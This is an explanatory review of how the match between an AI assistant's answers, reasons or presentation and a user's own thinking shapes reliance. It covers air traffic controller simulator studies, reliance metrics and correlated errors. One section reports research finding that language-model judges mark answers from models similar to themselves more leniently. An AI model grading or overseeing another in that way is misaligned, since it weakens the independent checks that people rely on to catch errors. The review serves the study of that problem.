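# How users' reliance on AI assistants depends on fit with their reasoning

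## What fit means and how reliance is measured

Doctors, pilots, air traffic controllers and office workers now make many of their decisions with software that proposes an answer but leaves the final choice to them. How they use the proposal depends partly on its quality and partly on its fit with their own thinking. Fit is the degree to which an assistant's answers, stated reasons, actual procedure or presentation match the user's own. "Assistant" here covers anything from a collision alarm to a chatbot. People tend to accept advice more readily when it fits. But an assistant that fits its user closely can still be wrong, and the user may see little reason to check a familiar answer for mistakes.

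*Strategic Conformance* (Westin, 2017), a doctoral thesis on decision aids for air traffic controllers, describes a simple conflict between two aircraft of the same type, flying at the same speed on tracks that cross at a right angle. If nobody intervenes, they reach the crossing point together. The controller can turn aircraft A to pass behind B, turn B to pass behind A, or turn both a little to share the detour. She can also send B across in front of A, which works but adds miles and requires more watching. Under international right-of-way rules, the aircraft that has the other on its right should give way, but controllers often disregard this rule and put one aircraft behind the other because the pair then needs little further attention.

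Suppose a controller prefers to put A behind B, but her software proposes a safe alternative, B behind A. She may still reject it, and an observer could not judge from her rejection whether she can spot bad advice, because the advice was not bad.

### Four kinds of match

The software in this example could match the controller in four ways. *Answer match* means that it recommends the turn she would have chosen, which air traffic researchers call product conformance. *Reason match* means that the reasons it states are ones she holds or would give. *Process match*, or process conformance, means that it reaches its answer by her method. *Presentation match* means that its output uses the concepts, order and displays she already thinks in, such as a new heading drawn on the radar picture rather than a table of coordinates.

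Any of these can hold without the others. The controller puts A behind B because she can then stop watching the pair. An optimiser might choose the same turn because it burns the least fuel, which gives her an answer match but no process match. Or the software might consider the same factors in the same order, workload first and distance second, but weight them slightly differently and put B behind A. Westin points out that nobody can tell from a solution alone how the solver reached it, although people routinely make such inferences about colleagues and friends.

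People also infer a machine's reasoning from its answers. Westin's central term, strategic conformance, means the match between a machine's and an air traffic controller's way of solving a problem. Its definition refers to the machine's *apparent* reasoning, which the controller infers from the turn the machine proposes. In Westin's simulator experiments, the researchers varied the answer and left controllers to infer the rest, so the results on strategic conformance are primarily about whether the machine's answer matched the controller's.

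That inference draws on the user's *mental model*, the picture of how a task or system behaves that she uses to predict it. A controller has a mental model of the traffic and, after some weeks with a decision aid, a rougher model of the aid. Designers try to improve her model of the aid through *transparency*, which is how much of the basis for its advice a system shows. Showing more helps only if the information is accurate. An explanation's *faithfulness* is how accurately it reports what produced the output, which is distinct from its *plausibility*, or how convincing the reader finds it.

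Suppose the fuel optimiser chooses A behind B, and a separate text module adds the line "needs less monitoring", which is the reason the controller herself would give. Reason match is perfect and plausibility is high, but the explanation is unfaithful because monitoring played no part in the choice. If the fuel figures were wrong, the line would not help her discover the error.

### Trust and reliance

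*Trust* is an attitude, the willingness to depend on the assistant, which researchers usually measure by questionnaire. *Reliance* is the behaviour of acting on the assistant's advice. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) insist on this distinction in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* and add that the two are not linearly related. Trust guides the intention to rely, but people also rely on a system to save time or lighten their workload, so a tired controller may accept a proposal she doesn't particularly trust.

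Some studies measure something between the two. *Neither Replacement nor Panacea* (2026) compares a dashboard with a language-model interface for industrial decisions and reports "intended reliance", meaning participants' stated willingness to use the system for later decisions. These answers do not show what participants did when the advice was wrong.

*Over-reliance* is following wrong advice, and *under-reliance* is rejecting correct advice. As an example of over-reliance, Ibrahim and colleagues describe a programmer who accepts code suggestions containing security holes, even though she has the knowledge to act differently. They also use the term more broadly for delegation that is undesirable in itself, which is harder to count. Over-reliance in the narrow sense is the complement of *error detection*, the share of the assistant's wrong outputs that the user rejects or corrects.

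### What an acceptance rate leaves out

If all the advice in a study is right, every acceptance is correct and every rejection is under-reliance, so over-reliance cannot occur. Users could accept 95 percent of the advice whether they checked all of it or none of it. A high acceptance rate therefore doesn't measure the quality of people's judgement unless some of the advice is wrong.

Even then, the acceptance rate alone tells us little about how good people's decisions are. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) gives an example in which an AI is right in two thirds of cases and people follow it in two thirds of cases. If they follow it whenever it is right and correct it whenever it is wrong, 100 percent of their decisions are right. If they override it only in cases where it was right, 33.3 percent are right.

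Final accuracy needs to be reported alongside error detection, because it can be higher for a user who catches fewer of the assistant's errors. In this example, an assistant is right in 80 of 100 cases, and each case has two options, so a user who rejects a wrong answer gets the right one. User 1 follows 60 of the 80 right answers and rejects 10 of the 20 wrong ones, which makes 70 correct decisions. User 2 follows 76 of the right answers and rejects 2 of the wrong ones, which makes 78. User 2 has the higher final accuracy but detects only 2 of the 20 errors, compared with User 1's 10.

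User 2 makes more right decisions than User 1 by accepting more of the assistant's answers. The assistant is right four times in five, so accepting more answers helps on average. User 2 accepts 16 more right answers than User 1 and 8 more wrong ones. Someone who accepted every answer unread would make more right decisions than either user, 80 in all, but would catch no errors. Which user does better overall depends on how harmful each kind of mistake is. User 1 accepts 10 wrong answers and rejects 20 right ones, while User 2 accepts 18 wrong answers and rejects 4 right ones. User 1 therefore does better if accepting a wrong answer is more than twice as harmful as rejecting a right one. In a control room or a hospital ward, it may be far more than twice as harmful.

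To separate how well people judge advice from how much of it they take, researchers borrow a measure from signal detection theory, the mathematics of telling a signal from noise. Write *H* for the share of right advice a user follows (the hit rate) and *F* for the share of wrong advice the user follows (the false-alarm rate). Then

d' = z(H) − z(F)

where z turns a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve: z(0.50) is 0, and z(0.95) is about 1.64, because 95 percent of the curve lies below that point. For User 1, H is 60/80 = 0.75 and F is 10/20 = 0.50, so d' is 0.67 − 0, about 0.67. For User 2, H is 0.95 and F is 0.90, so d' is 1.64 − 1.28, about 0.36. User 2's *discrimination*, the ability to tell right advice from wrong apart from how often advice is followed overall, is a little over half of User 1's.

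*Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019) sets out the basic model for warning systems and their operators. Signal and noise each produce a bell curve of impressions, the two curves have the same width, and d' is the distance between their peaks in standard deviations. For advice, one curve holds the user's impressions of right answers and the other those of wrong answers. When d' is zero, the curves coincide and the user cannot tell right answers from wrong ones. A separate quantity, the response bias c = −½[z(H) + z(F)], measures the user's threshold for accepting advice and is negative for people inclined to accept. It is about −0.34 for User 1 and −1.46 for User 2.

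Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, applied these formulas to ten existing datasets with more than 41,000 human judgements, on tasks from skin cancer diagnosis to spotting deepfakes. When the AI disagreed with people, they switched to its answer in 34 percent of cases where it was right and 20 percent of cases where it was wrong. Putting these two averages directly into the formula gives a d' of roughly 0.43, though Berger and colleagues calculate d' separately for each dataset. Discrimination was therefore weak, and unlike User 2, these people were biased towards keeping their own answer.

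### When user and assistant already agree

Berger and colleagues calculate their rates using only cases in which the person first disagreed with the AI. The 100-case example counts every case, so User 2's figures could come from someone who never looked at the advice, but whose own answers happened to match the assistant's on 76 of the cases it got right and 18 of those it got wrong. This person would not be following the assistant; the two would only tend to be wrong on the same cases, which is called error correlation.

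*Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) states that nobody can infer reliance from the outcome when a person's first decision agrees with the AI's advice. To make the measurement of reliance more statistically rigorous, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, define it as the probability that the decision-maker follows the AI's recommendation. They separate losses caused by relying too much or too little from losses caused by failing to distinguish between cases.

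The rule is a problem for research on fit because answer match is the same thing as initial agreement. Excluding cases of agreement makes the measurement cleaner, but it also removes the cases in which the user and the assistant make the same mistake.

*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews how studies measure appropriate reliance, which roughly means following the AI when it is right and not when it is wrong. Raees and Papangelis searched two databases for work from 2018 onwards, got 729 results, and kept the 22 peer-reviewed experiments that measured appropriate reliance by what people did. They found three views of how to count it.

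Ten studies took what they call the traditional view, which looks only at the advice and the final decision. Ten took the appropriateness view, which Max Schemmer and colleagues introduced in 2023. It compares people's decisions before and after the advice, and yields two rates: how often people who started out wrong switched to right advice, and how often people who started out right held firm against wrong advice. The remaining two took the dominance view, which asks whether the technology's pull on the user did good or harm. The views part company most clearly when the advice is wrong:

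| User's first choice | User's final choice | Traditional view | Appropriateness view | Dominance view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| wrong | wrong | over-reliance | not counted | detrimental reliance |
| wrong | right | appropriate reliance | not counted | beneficial under-reliance |
| right | wrong | over-reliance | incorrect AI reliance | detrimental over-reliance |
| right | right | appropriate reliance | correct self-reliance | beneficial self-reliance |

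The top row is the shared mistake, in which the assistant confirms a user's error. The traditional view does not distinguish it from a case where bad advice talks a user out of a right answer, and the appropriateness view leaves it out. Only the dominance view gives it a separate label, and only two of the 22 studies used that view. A study can therefore report good figures for appropriate reliance without counting the errors that the assistant confirmed.

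The studies also differed in their metrics. Sixteen reported the accuracy of final decisions, the measure on which User 2 beats User 1. Thirteen reported over-reliance and eight under-reliance. The review itself uses "over-reliance" inconsistently. In the text, it means agreeing with wrong advice, but the formula in the appendix counts only cases where people changed a correct first decision to a wrong one.

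Many of the studies also asked participants about confidence, trust or the usefulness of the system. Raees and Papangelis conclude that such ratings do not show whether people rely on a system appropriately. They note that users can express high trust in a system that aligns with them without any objective sign that they rely on it well. Higher reported trust in a matching assistant is therefore weak evidence that the match helped users decide.

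The experiments behind these counts were also rather uniform. Twenty of the 22 used lay people or crowd workers, seven simulated the AI, and most measured one-off encounters, so they provide little evidence about how an expert behaves after a year with the same tool. Nearly all the metrics are designed for tasks with a known right answer and advice that people either accept or reject. They are poorly suited to language models, because a chatbot's paragraph can be right in its first half and wrong in its second. A user who keeps the first half and rewrites the second has neither accepted nor rejected the advice.

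## Why a match could raise acceptance and hide errors

Researchers took up fit because controllers kept rejecting software built to help them. A conflict-prediction aid called URET often warned controllers about conflicts they had already seen, so they used it mainly to amend routes and to replace the strips they use to keep track of flights. In simulations of newer aids, controllers sometimes felt that they were fighting the automation over how to separate two aircraft. Westin attributes part of this resistance to a mismatch between how controllers and their software solve problems. To argue for closing that gap, he draws on research into why people adopt new tools and on how quickly an expert can judge a familiar answer.

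### Compatibility and adoption

In the sociologist Everett Rogers's theory of how innovations spread, people hear of an innovation, form an attitude to it and then decide whether to adopt it, so they can reject it before using it. Rogers lists five properties that affect the rate of adoption: the innovation's advantage over what it replaces, its complexity, how easily people can try it, how visible its results are to others, and its *compatibility*, or fit with people's values, experience and needs. Westin counts compatibility among the strongest influences on early acceptance.

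In the Technology Acceptance Model, a separate theory from information systems research, people's willingness to use a technology depends on whether they believe it will improve their performance and be easy to use. The original version left out compatibility. Later versions include it as an influence on both beliefs, so a tool that suits the way someone already works seems more useful and easier to use.

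The *Automation Acceptance Model* combines these theories with research on automation, and adds compatibility and trust as key influences on acceptance. It also includes feedback from use to belief, because a controller needs some trust in a decision aid before she will start using it, but can develop trust in it only through use. Compatibility can help her start, since a first proposal that resembles what she would have done gives her a reason to consider the second.

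This argument has gaps. Researchers have mostly applied the adoption theories to technology that gathers and analyses information, and much less to technology that recommends decisions. The theories also concern the choice to adopt a system, whereas a controller accepts or rejects each proposal separately, and Westin notes that nobody has established a link between the two. Without one, matching individual proposals won't get a system adopted. The argument would also fail if, after a few weeks, controllers came to trust a mismatched aid as much as a matched one, and Westin expects a match to matter most when an aid is new. He also warns that personalised systems can influence trust regardless of how reliable they are.

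### How an expert judges a familiar answer

A match might also make proposals easier to check. Conflict-solving algorithms typically offer a single, mathematically optimal answer. Controllers tend to settle for a solution that is good enough, so an optimal answer can be hard for them to evaluate if they can't see why it is better than the obvious one. Kirwan and Flynn, whose work Westin draws on, considered this problem for CORA, a European aid that took its proposals from a library of controllers' own strategies. They argued that a controller can evaluate a proposal quickly if it resembles one she might have thought of and she can readily infer the reason for it. They also expected her to notice more easily when something had gone wrong with the system. But they list the objection that such an aid will make the same mistakes as the controller.

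Goodrich and Boer's research on adaptive cruise control gives some support to the idea that a match makes faults easier to notice. They designed a system that imitated how drivers brake, regulate speed and keep their distance, which is a process match. According to Westin, tuning the system to drivers' behaviour helped drivers detect its limits and return to manual control. A likely reason is that a driver knows when she would brake, so she notices when the car does not. This helps her catch failures where the system departs from the shared method, but not failures where that method is wrong for the situation.

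After his experiments, Westin proposed a model of how a controller reacts to a proposal. She picks up cues from the display and searches her memory for similar conflicts, rules and procedures. If the conflict and its solution are familiar, she can act almost at once. If they are partly familiar, she follows a short routine for what to look for, when to stop looking and which rule to apply. If they are unfamiliar, she looks for more information. Finally, she accepts the proposal if it fits her preferences. She may notice a flaw along the way, but this last step tests the proposal's quality only to the extent that her preferences are sound.

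Every proposal in Westin's experiments was safe, and he excluded over-reliance from the scope of his thesis. A fast response might therefore mean either that the controller checked the proposal efficiently or that she recognised it and skipped the check.

A stronger argument for matching is that people can check only reasoning they can follow. An answer may not reveal a faulty step behind it, so a user may need to follow the reasoning to find the fault. In *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, Miller (2017) makes the related argument that designers should study how people explain things to each other, since most had relied on their own intuition about what makes a good explanation. He also points out that people bring cognitive biases to explanations, so an explanation designed around human habits may also suit those biases.

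Users can sometimes check an assistant's answer without following its reasoning. An air traffic controller can project two flight paths forward and see whether the aircraft will stay five nautical miles apart, whatever algorithm produced the headings. Following the reasoning matters more when checking the answer directly is about as hard as producing it. Even then, it helps only if the stated reasoning actually produced the answer and the user takes the time to go through it.

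### Inferring the same reasoning from the same answer

Westin expects an operator who sees her own solution on the screen to assume the machine has the same reasons she does, so she doesn't have to work out what it is doing. Yang, Folke and Shafto (2022) base a formal theory on this tendency in *A Psychological Theory of Explainability*. They propose that, without an explanation, people expect an AI to decide as they would, and that when people see an explanation, they compare it with the one they would have given.

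The theory applies to image classifiers that explain themselves with a saliency map, a picture that highlights the regions with the most influence on the classifier's answer. Write *x* for the image, *c* for a possible label and *e* for the map. The person's belief that the AI chose label *c* is then

P(c | e, x) ∝ p(e | c, x) × P(c | x)

The last term is her expectation before she sees the map. The term before it is the probability that she would have given this map as her own explanation for *c*. This probability falls exponentially as the map becomes less similar to the one she would draw.

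To test the theory, Yang and colleagues showed participants 89 images, 59 of which the AI had misclassified, and asked them to guess which of two labels the AI had chosen. Only some participants saw the maps. A separate group marked the regions they considered important for each label. The theory's predictions correlated strongly with the guesses of those who saw the maps (0.86). Participants predicted the AI's answers but did not have to accept or correct them, so the study examined their mental models of the AI and did not test whether they would detect its errors.

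It does suggest how an explanation can correct a mistaken assumption of similarity. In one example, participants expected the AI to label an image "toaster", but the map looked more like a justification for "quill", and they correctly concluded that the AI had chosen that label. The map could change their minds because it differed from what they would have drawn for "toaster". Tailoring every explanation to resemble the user's own reasons for the answer removes this kind of clue.

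A matching answer is stronger evidence of a shared method when other methods would have been less likely to produce it. Suppose a controller thinks her aid is equally likely to minimise monitoring, as she does, or to minimise fuel. In the current conflict, the first method would always put aircraft A behind B, and the second would do so half the time. If the aid proposes A behind B, the probability that it shares her method rises from one half to two thirds. Five such matches, in unrelated conflicts, would raise it to 97 percent. But if both methods give the same answer in every routine conflict, even a thousand routine matches would leave the probability at one half. She can therefore reasonably infer the aid's method from its answers only if she has seen it handle conflicts in which the two methods would give different answers.

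### What shared errors do to agreement

Suppose the aid does share the controller's method. If she habitually underestimates how far an aircraft flies on before it starts to turn, an aid that learned from her past solutions may also leave too little room. Its proposal will then look familiar to her, and its spacing will look normal.

The cost of such shared errors can be calculated for a simple case. A user and an assistant each choose between two options, and on their own the user is wrong in 20 percent of cases and the assistant in 10 percent. If their errors are independent, both are wrong in 0.2 × 0.1 = 2 percent of cases. If the errors are correlated, the joint probability increases by the correlation, ρ, multiplied by the two standard deviations, which are √(0.2 × 0.8) = 0.4 and √(0.1 × 0.9) = 0.3:

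P(both wrong) = 0.02 + 0.12ρ

With only two options, the user and the assistant agree whenever both are right or both are wrong, so the rate of agreement is 0.70 + 2 × P(both wrong).

| Error correlation | Both wrong | Assistant's errors that the user shares | Agreement | Agreed answers that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 20% | 74% | 2.7% |
| 0.25 | 5% | 50% | 80% | 6.3% |
| 0.5 | 8% | 80% | 86% | 9.3% |

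Neither party's accuracy changes from row to row, but their agreement becomes weaker evidence that an answer is right as their errors become more correlated. Any answer from this assistant has a 10 percent chance of being wrong. If the user agrees with the answer, that chance falls to 2.7 percent when errors are independent, but only to 9.3 percent when their correlation is 0.5. The user cannot directly notice that agreement has become less informative, and may even think better of the assistant because it agrees with her more often.

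Suppose a user accepts every answer on which she and the assistant agree, and investigates and correctly resolves every disagreement. She ends up wrong in 2 percent of cases if their errors are independent and in 8 percent if their errors have a correlation of 0.5. The 8 percent error rate is only two percentage points lower than if she had accepted everything the assistant proposed. According to the formula, if a designer tunes an assistant to agree with its user more often without making it more accurate, every six percentage points of added agreement consist of three points of shared right answers and three points of shared errors.

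This argument depends on the accuracies staying fixed. If borrowing an expert's method halves the assistant's error rate to 5 percent, then even when the user shares 80 percent of those errors, only 4.8 percent of agreed answers are wrong. The argument also assumes that the user's errors come from something the assistant has copied. If a controller's attention lapses because she is tired, software that applies her method need not make the same errors. A presentation match, such as drawing the new heading on the radar picture, also need not change which answers are wrong.

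People may also catch their own mistakes when they see them again. Controllers in Westin's first experiment rejected about a quarter of the proposals that replayed their own solutions. In an earlier study by Fuld and colleagues, operators who watched disguised replays of their own performance were more likely to attribute faults to the automation than to themselves.

### Error overlap between language models

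Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured how far language models make the same mistakes. They started from error consistency, which Geirhos and colleagues had introduced in 2020 to compare the mistakes of image classifiers with those of people. It takes the share of cases in which both parties are right or both are wrong, *c*<sub>obs</sub>, and compares it with the share to expect by chance from their accuracies, *c*<sub>exp</sub>:

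k = (c<sub>obs</sub> − c<sub>exp</sub>) / (1 − c<sub>exp</sub>)

For the user and assistant in the table, *c*<sub>exp</sub> is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74, and *k* is 0, 0.23 and 0.46 in the three rows. The correction for chance is necessary because two accurate models often agree even if their errors are unrelated. If each is right 90 percent of the time, both will be right in 81 percent of cases.

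When a question has more than two options, error consistency counts two different wrong answers as a match. To correct this, Goel and colleagues developed Chance Adjusted Probabilistic Agreement (CAPA), which counts them as a disagreement. CAPA also uses the probability that each model assigns to every option. Its observed agreement is the chance that two models would give the same answer if each drew one at random according to its probabilities. To calculate the agreement expected by chance, CAPA assumes that each model gives the right option the probability it gives right options on average, and spreads the rest evenly over the wrong ones. A CAPA of 0 means that two models agree no more than independent models with the same accuracies would, and higher values mean that their mistakes overlap more.

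They then examined language models as judges, a common and cheap substitute for human graders. Nine models judged the answers of 39 models to 8,707 questions from MMLU-Pro, a test of difficult problems in 14 fields. The 39 models answered each question once as multiple choice and once in free text. The multiple-choice answers were used to measure each model's accuracy and its similarity to the judge. Each judge marked the free-text answers right or wrong without an answer key.

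Judges gave higher marks to models that were more similar to them, with an average correlation of 0.84. For example, the judge Qwen2.5-72B marked 71 percent of answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B as correct, compared with 67 percent of those from Llama-3.1-70B, even though the small Qwen model had scored lower on the multiple-choice version (41 percent versus 51 percent). Some of the overall correlation arises because more accurate models both resemble capable judges and deserve higher marks. With accuracy held constant, the correlation was between 0.35 and 0.65 and still statistically significant for all nine judges.

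Goel and colleagues measured how the number of answers a judge accepted varied with the match between its mistakes and those of the model it judged. Many of the answers were wrong. The pattern could arise because judges overlook errors they share or because they are lenient towards anything familiar. They acknowledge that they have shown only a correlation. To establish a cause, they would need a way to make a model less similar to its judge without making it less capable. The judges date from 2024, so the effect may be larger or smaller in current models, and people reviewing an assistant's work may behave differently from both older and current models. The nearest human parallel Goel and colleagues cite is a study of recruiters who preferred candidates with skills like their own.

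Goel and colleagues also found that when a small model labelled the training data for a larger one, the larger model improved more on tasks where the two had made less similar mistakes. Among 130 models, the more accurate ones made more similar mistakes, even though the study compared only models from different developers. If the trend continues, someone who asks a second model to check the first will get a less independent opinion as models improve.

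### When an explanation helps

An explanation could expose errors that agreement hides, but only if it looks acceptable to the user more often when the answer is right than when it is wrong. Write *a* for the rate at which she finds explanations of right answers acceptable, and *b* for the same rate with wrong answers. After an acceptable explanation, the odds that the answer is right are

odds before the explanation × a / b

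An assistant with 90 percent accuracy has odds of 9 to 1 of being right. If *a* is 0.9 and *b* is 0.3, an acceptable explanation triples the odds to 27 to 1, which leaves a 3.6 percent chance of error. If a designer tailors the explanations to the user's way of thinking and the rates rise to 0.98 and 0.7, the odds are only 12.6 to 1, and the chance of error is 7.4 percent. The user finds more of the explanations convincing, but a convincing explanation is now weaker evidence that the answer is right. If *a* and *b* were equal, the chance of error would stay at 10 percent however persuasive the explanations were.

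Suppose the user follows the advice if she finds its explanation acceptable and rejects it otherwise. Tailoring the explanation then cuts the share of errors she detects from 70 to 30 percent. If each case has two options, her final accuracy still rises from 88 to 91.2 percent, because she rejects far fewer right answers. Her ability to tell right advice from wrong, measured by d', falls from 1.81 to 1.53.

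This objection applies to tailoring that makes bad reasons look better, not to tailoring that raises *a* and leaves *b* unchanged. If *a* rises to 0.98 and *b* stays at 0.3, the chance of error after an acceptable explanation falls to 3.3 percent. Familiar units and a familiar order might even lower *b* by making bad reasons easier to recognise.

That risk is greatest when an explanation is plausible but not faithful. Cabitza, Fregosi and colleagues point out in *Explanations considered harmful* that the advice and the explanation typically come from separate modules, often built on different techniques, so the two can diverge. They use the term "white-box paradox" for when a plausible explanation persuades someone to follow wrong advice. A poor explanation can also lead someone to reject right advice.

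Their experiment tested the reverse case. Twenty-two master's students solved 19 logic puzzles with a simulated version of ChatGPT, which gave the right answer to 13. Seven of the right answers came with sound explanations and six with misleading ones. In one puzzle, the assistant correctly picked "flowers" as the odd word out, but said the other words were colours, when they were all names of flowers. Students did significantly worse when a right answer came with a misleading explanation than when it came with a sound one.

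Their confidence did not differ significantly, which Cabitza and colleagues take as a sign that the students had not noticed the problem, but this is weak evidence with so few participants. The two kinds of explanation also came with different puzzles, so differences in difficulty may explain part of the gap in accuracy. Because all six wrong answers had misleading explanations, the experiment could not show whether a better explanation would have made wrong advice more persuasive.

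Even a faithful explanation can leave an error unnoticed when the user and assistant share a false assumption. Suppose an aid turns aircraft B behind aircraft A on the assumption that A will hold its speed, and faithfully reports this. If the controller assumes the same, she will find nothing wrong with the aid's reasoning, even if A is already slowing down. A display of A's measured speed over the last minute would give her a better chance of catching the error.

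## Simulator experiments on advice that matches controllers' own solutions

To test answer match directly, researchers in three linked projects recorded how air traffic controllers solved conflicts between aircraft, then gave the same controllers advice that did or did not resemble those solutions. The first project, MUFASA, started from a thought experiment about whether a controller would take advice from a machine that solved conflicts exactly as she does. Nobody knew how to build such a machine, so Westin and his collaborators imitated one by showing controllers their own past solutions and saying that the software had produced them.

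### Disguised replays at Shannon

Sixteen controllers from the Shannon control centre in Ireland took part. They had 2.5 years of experience on average, and three were trainees. In the first week, they solved conflicts by hand in 16 two-minute traffic scenarios, which ran at four times real speed. The researchers had made these scenarios from four originals, rotating each one to make four versions and renaming the points where aircraft left the airspace, so that controllers would not notice they were solving the same conflict again.

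Two weeks later, the controllers handled the same traffic again, this time with a decision aid. For each conflict, the aid proposed a new heading, a new speed or both, and the controller had 15 seconds to accept or reject the proposal. Half of the proposals came from the controller's own solutions to that conflict, and the rest came from a colleague who had solved it differently, for example by moving the other aircraft. The controllers said afterwards that they had not recognised their own solutions.

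They accepted these solutions more often than their colleagues' and responded to them faster:

| | Own earlier solution | Colleague's solution |
|---|---|---|
| Proposals accepted | 75.0% | 56.6% |
| Average response time | 4.9 s | 5.9 s |
| Time to accept | 4.4 s | 5.0 s |
| Time to reject | 6.0 s | 7.2 s |

The difference in acceptance was statistically significant (p = 0.005). *MUFASA 2*, TU Delft's project page for the follow-up study, reports that controllers rejected 61 of the 256 proposals that matched their own solutions, which would make the acceptance rate 76.2 percent. Westin's thesis reports 64 rejections, which is probably right because it fits the total of 337 acceptances among 512 proposals. The 512 proposals work out to 32 per controller, presumably because each controller went through the 16 scenarios twice, once with each of the aid's two settings. In one setting, an unanswered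 proposal lapsed, and in the other, it took effect automatically. The setting made no difference to the results, so Westin merged the two.

Controllers responded faster to advice that matched their own solutions than to their colleagues' solutions, partly because they accepted it more often and accepting a proposal took less time than rejecting one. The difference in acceptance rates accounts for roughly a third of the gap in average response time.

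Heavier traffic raised acceptance almost as much as a match did. Controllers accepted 74.6 percent of proposals in busy scenarios and 57.0 percent in quiet ones. Several said that when the workload was high, they tended to react to the display and cut short their own assessment of the conflict. Westin suggests that time pressure kept them from evaluating the proposals fully. If so, acceptance rose at least partly because controllers checked less, though the busy and quiet scenarios also contained different conflicts, which may explain part of the gap.

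The comparison between a controller's own solutions and her colleagues' may also confound similarity with quality. In all four conflicts, the geometry favoured some solutions over others, for instance because they needed a shorter detour. If most controllers chose the better solution, the contrasting solutions they later saw would often have been worse. They may have rejected some of these for being inefficient rather than for differing from their own. To rule this out, the researchers would have had to present each solution equally often as a match and as a mismatch, but they could use any colleague's contrasting solution that worked.

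The instructions also affect how to read the results. The researchers told controllers that the advice would always solve the conflict, though not necessarily in the best way, and encouraged them to look for solutions they preferred. Controllers who rejected a proposal for one they liked better were therefore following instructions. Controllers also had little reason to check whether a proposal was safe.

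### Why controllers rejected their own solutions

In *An Empirical Investigation Into Three Underlying Factors Affecting Automation Acceptance* (2015), Westin, Borst and Hilburn examined three possible reasons why controllers had turned down a quarter of their own solutions. Controllers might solve the same conflict differently from one day to the next, they might be biased against automation or against advice from anyone, or the display might not have made clear why the proposed solution made sense.

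Fourteen Swedish controllers took part, nine of them trainees and five experienced. Each first solved a disguised right-angle conflict between two aircraft four times by hand. How consistent they were depended on how the researchers described a solution. Seven always had the aircraft they moved first pass behind the other, four always had it pass in front, and three did each twice. But only three always turned the same aircraft to the right, and four regularly moved both aircraft.

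The researchers also classified solutions by how the two aircraft ended up, regardless of which one had moved. By this measure, seven of the 14 controllers always put A behind B. In a questionnaire about how they would prefer to solve the conflict, none of the 14 said they would put A behind B, and four said they would put B behind A. An aid based on these stated preferences would have contradicted what half of the controllers did.

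Westin later pooled the manual solutions from all three of his simulator studies and found a similar pattern. Controllers were consistent in their broad approach, such as whether to move one aircraft or both and whether to pass in front or behind, but not in details such as which way to turn and by how many degrees.

MUFASA had defined a match partly by these details. Some of its replays may therefore have differed from what the controller would have done that day, and some of her colleagues' solutions may have produced exactly the arrangement she wanted. The response times also suggest that some solutions were misclassified. Westin had expected controllers to quickly reject a solution that was clearly not their own, yet they took longest to reject their colleagues' solutions. He suspects that some of the rejected "own" solutions were poor matches. Such errors would make the effect of a match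 look smaller than it is.

All of these simulators used the Solution Space Diagram, a ring around the selected aircraft that marks which headings would lead to a conflict. The experiment with trainees compared two versions of it. One showed only the headings available at the aircraft's current speed. The other showed all available speeds at once, so the blocked regions appeared as triangles that roughly indicated where the other aircraft was. The trainees found the second version more cluttered but said it made the reasons behind a proposal easier to understand. Acceptance was the same with both displays.

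The trainees accepted 14 of the 18 proposals that matched their own style (77.8 percent) and 12 of the 18 that did not (66.7 percent), a difference that was not statistically significant. Westin and colleagues present the result as a replication of MUFASA, though with a much smaller effect, while *Automation Transparency and Personalized Decision Support* (2016), a separate report on the same trainees, describes the effect as similar in size to those in earlier studies. The sample is too small to settle the size of the effect. Even if all 36 responses were independent, the 95 percent confidence interval would run from 18 percentage points in favour of the contrasting advice to 40 in favour of the matching advice, a range that includes both MUFASA's result and no effect.

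The display may also have changed which solutions matched a trainee's own. With the triangles, the trainees tended to use speed changes more, though three people accounted for most of the difference. The researchers had derived each trainee's "own" solutions from a session with the simpler display, so, as Westin points out, those solutions may no longer have matched what the trainee would have done with the triangles. An aid fitted to a user's habits on one display may need refitting when the display changes.

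The experiment with the five experienced controllers tested whether the supposed source of the advice mattered. In one run, the researchers told them that another controller had produced the advice, and in the other that automation had. The controllers accepted 19 of the 20 proposals, so their behaviour did not differ between human and automated advice, or between matching and contrasting advice. Some admitted in a questionnaire that they had accepted proposals they disagreed with.

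Although the solutions were the same, the controllers rated those attributed to a person as slightly safer and more efficient. The largest difference, 19 percent, was in how closely the solutions resembled what they would have done themselves. With so few participants, this is only weak evidence that people see more of their own thinking in advice when they believe it comes from a colleague.

Westin and colleagues compare these controllers to students in an earlier experiment by Wiegmann. Some of the students agreed with a diagnostic aid in most trials, even though it was wrong 20 percent of the time. People who use this strategy will catch about the same number of the aid's errors whether or not its advice matches their own solutions.

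### Personal, group and optimised advice

The third project, MAHALO, set out to replace the replays with machine learning. In *Personalized and transparent AI support for ATC conflict detection and resolution*, Westin, Borst and colleagues describe two simulations with 34 controllers, one in Italy and one in Sweden. The researchers excluded two controllers because of faulty data, leaving 18 in Italy and 14 in Sweden. These controllers had much more experience than those at Shannon, averaging 21 years in Italy and 16.5 in Sweden.

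Each controller first solved six conflict scenarios by hand, six times each. Four to six weeks later, the same controllers supervised an automated agent that proposed a new heading for one of the two aircraft in a conflict. They worked through two of the original scenarios, A and B, nine times each, once for every combination of three kinds of advice and three levels of transparency.

*Group advice* came from a neural network trained on the solutions of all the controllers. The network classified images of the Solution Space Diagram using labels such as "turn aircraft A 11 to 15 degrees". In Italy, the researchers trained it on 720 solutions, and in Sweden on 1,296 solutions from both countries.

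*Optimised advice* came from an algorithm, not from the controllers' solutions. The algorithm treats aircraft like electric charges that repel each other and are attracted to their destinations. A learning agent adjusted how far apart the algorithm kept the aircraft and how early it acted, to prevent a loss of separation while adding as little distance as possible. The agent had different options in Italy and Sweden. In Italy, its advice came early and left the aircraft 6.6 to 7.7 nautical miles apart at their closest point, while in Sweden it came later and left them about 10.5 nautical miles apart.

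*Personal advice* was supposed to come from the same type of network as the group advice, trained separately on each controller's solutions. But 36 solutions per person were too few for stable results, so the researchers built the personal models by hand, looking for a pattern in each controller's six solutions to the conflict in question. A few controllers solved it the same way every time, but most varied in which aircraft they turned, in which direction, and how much space they left.

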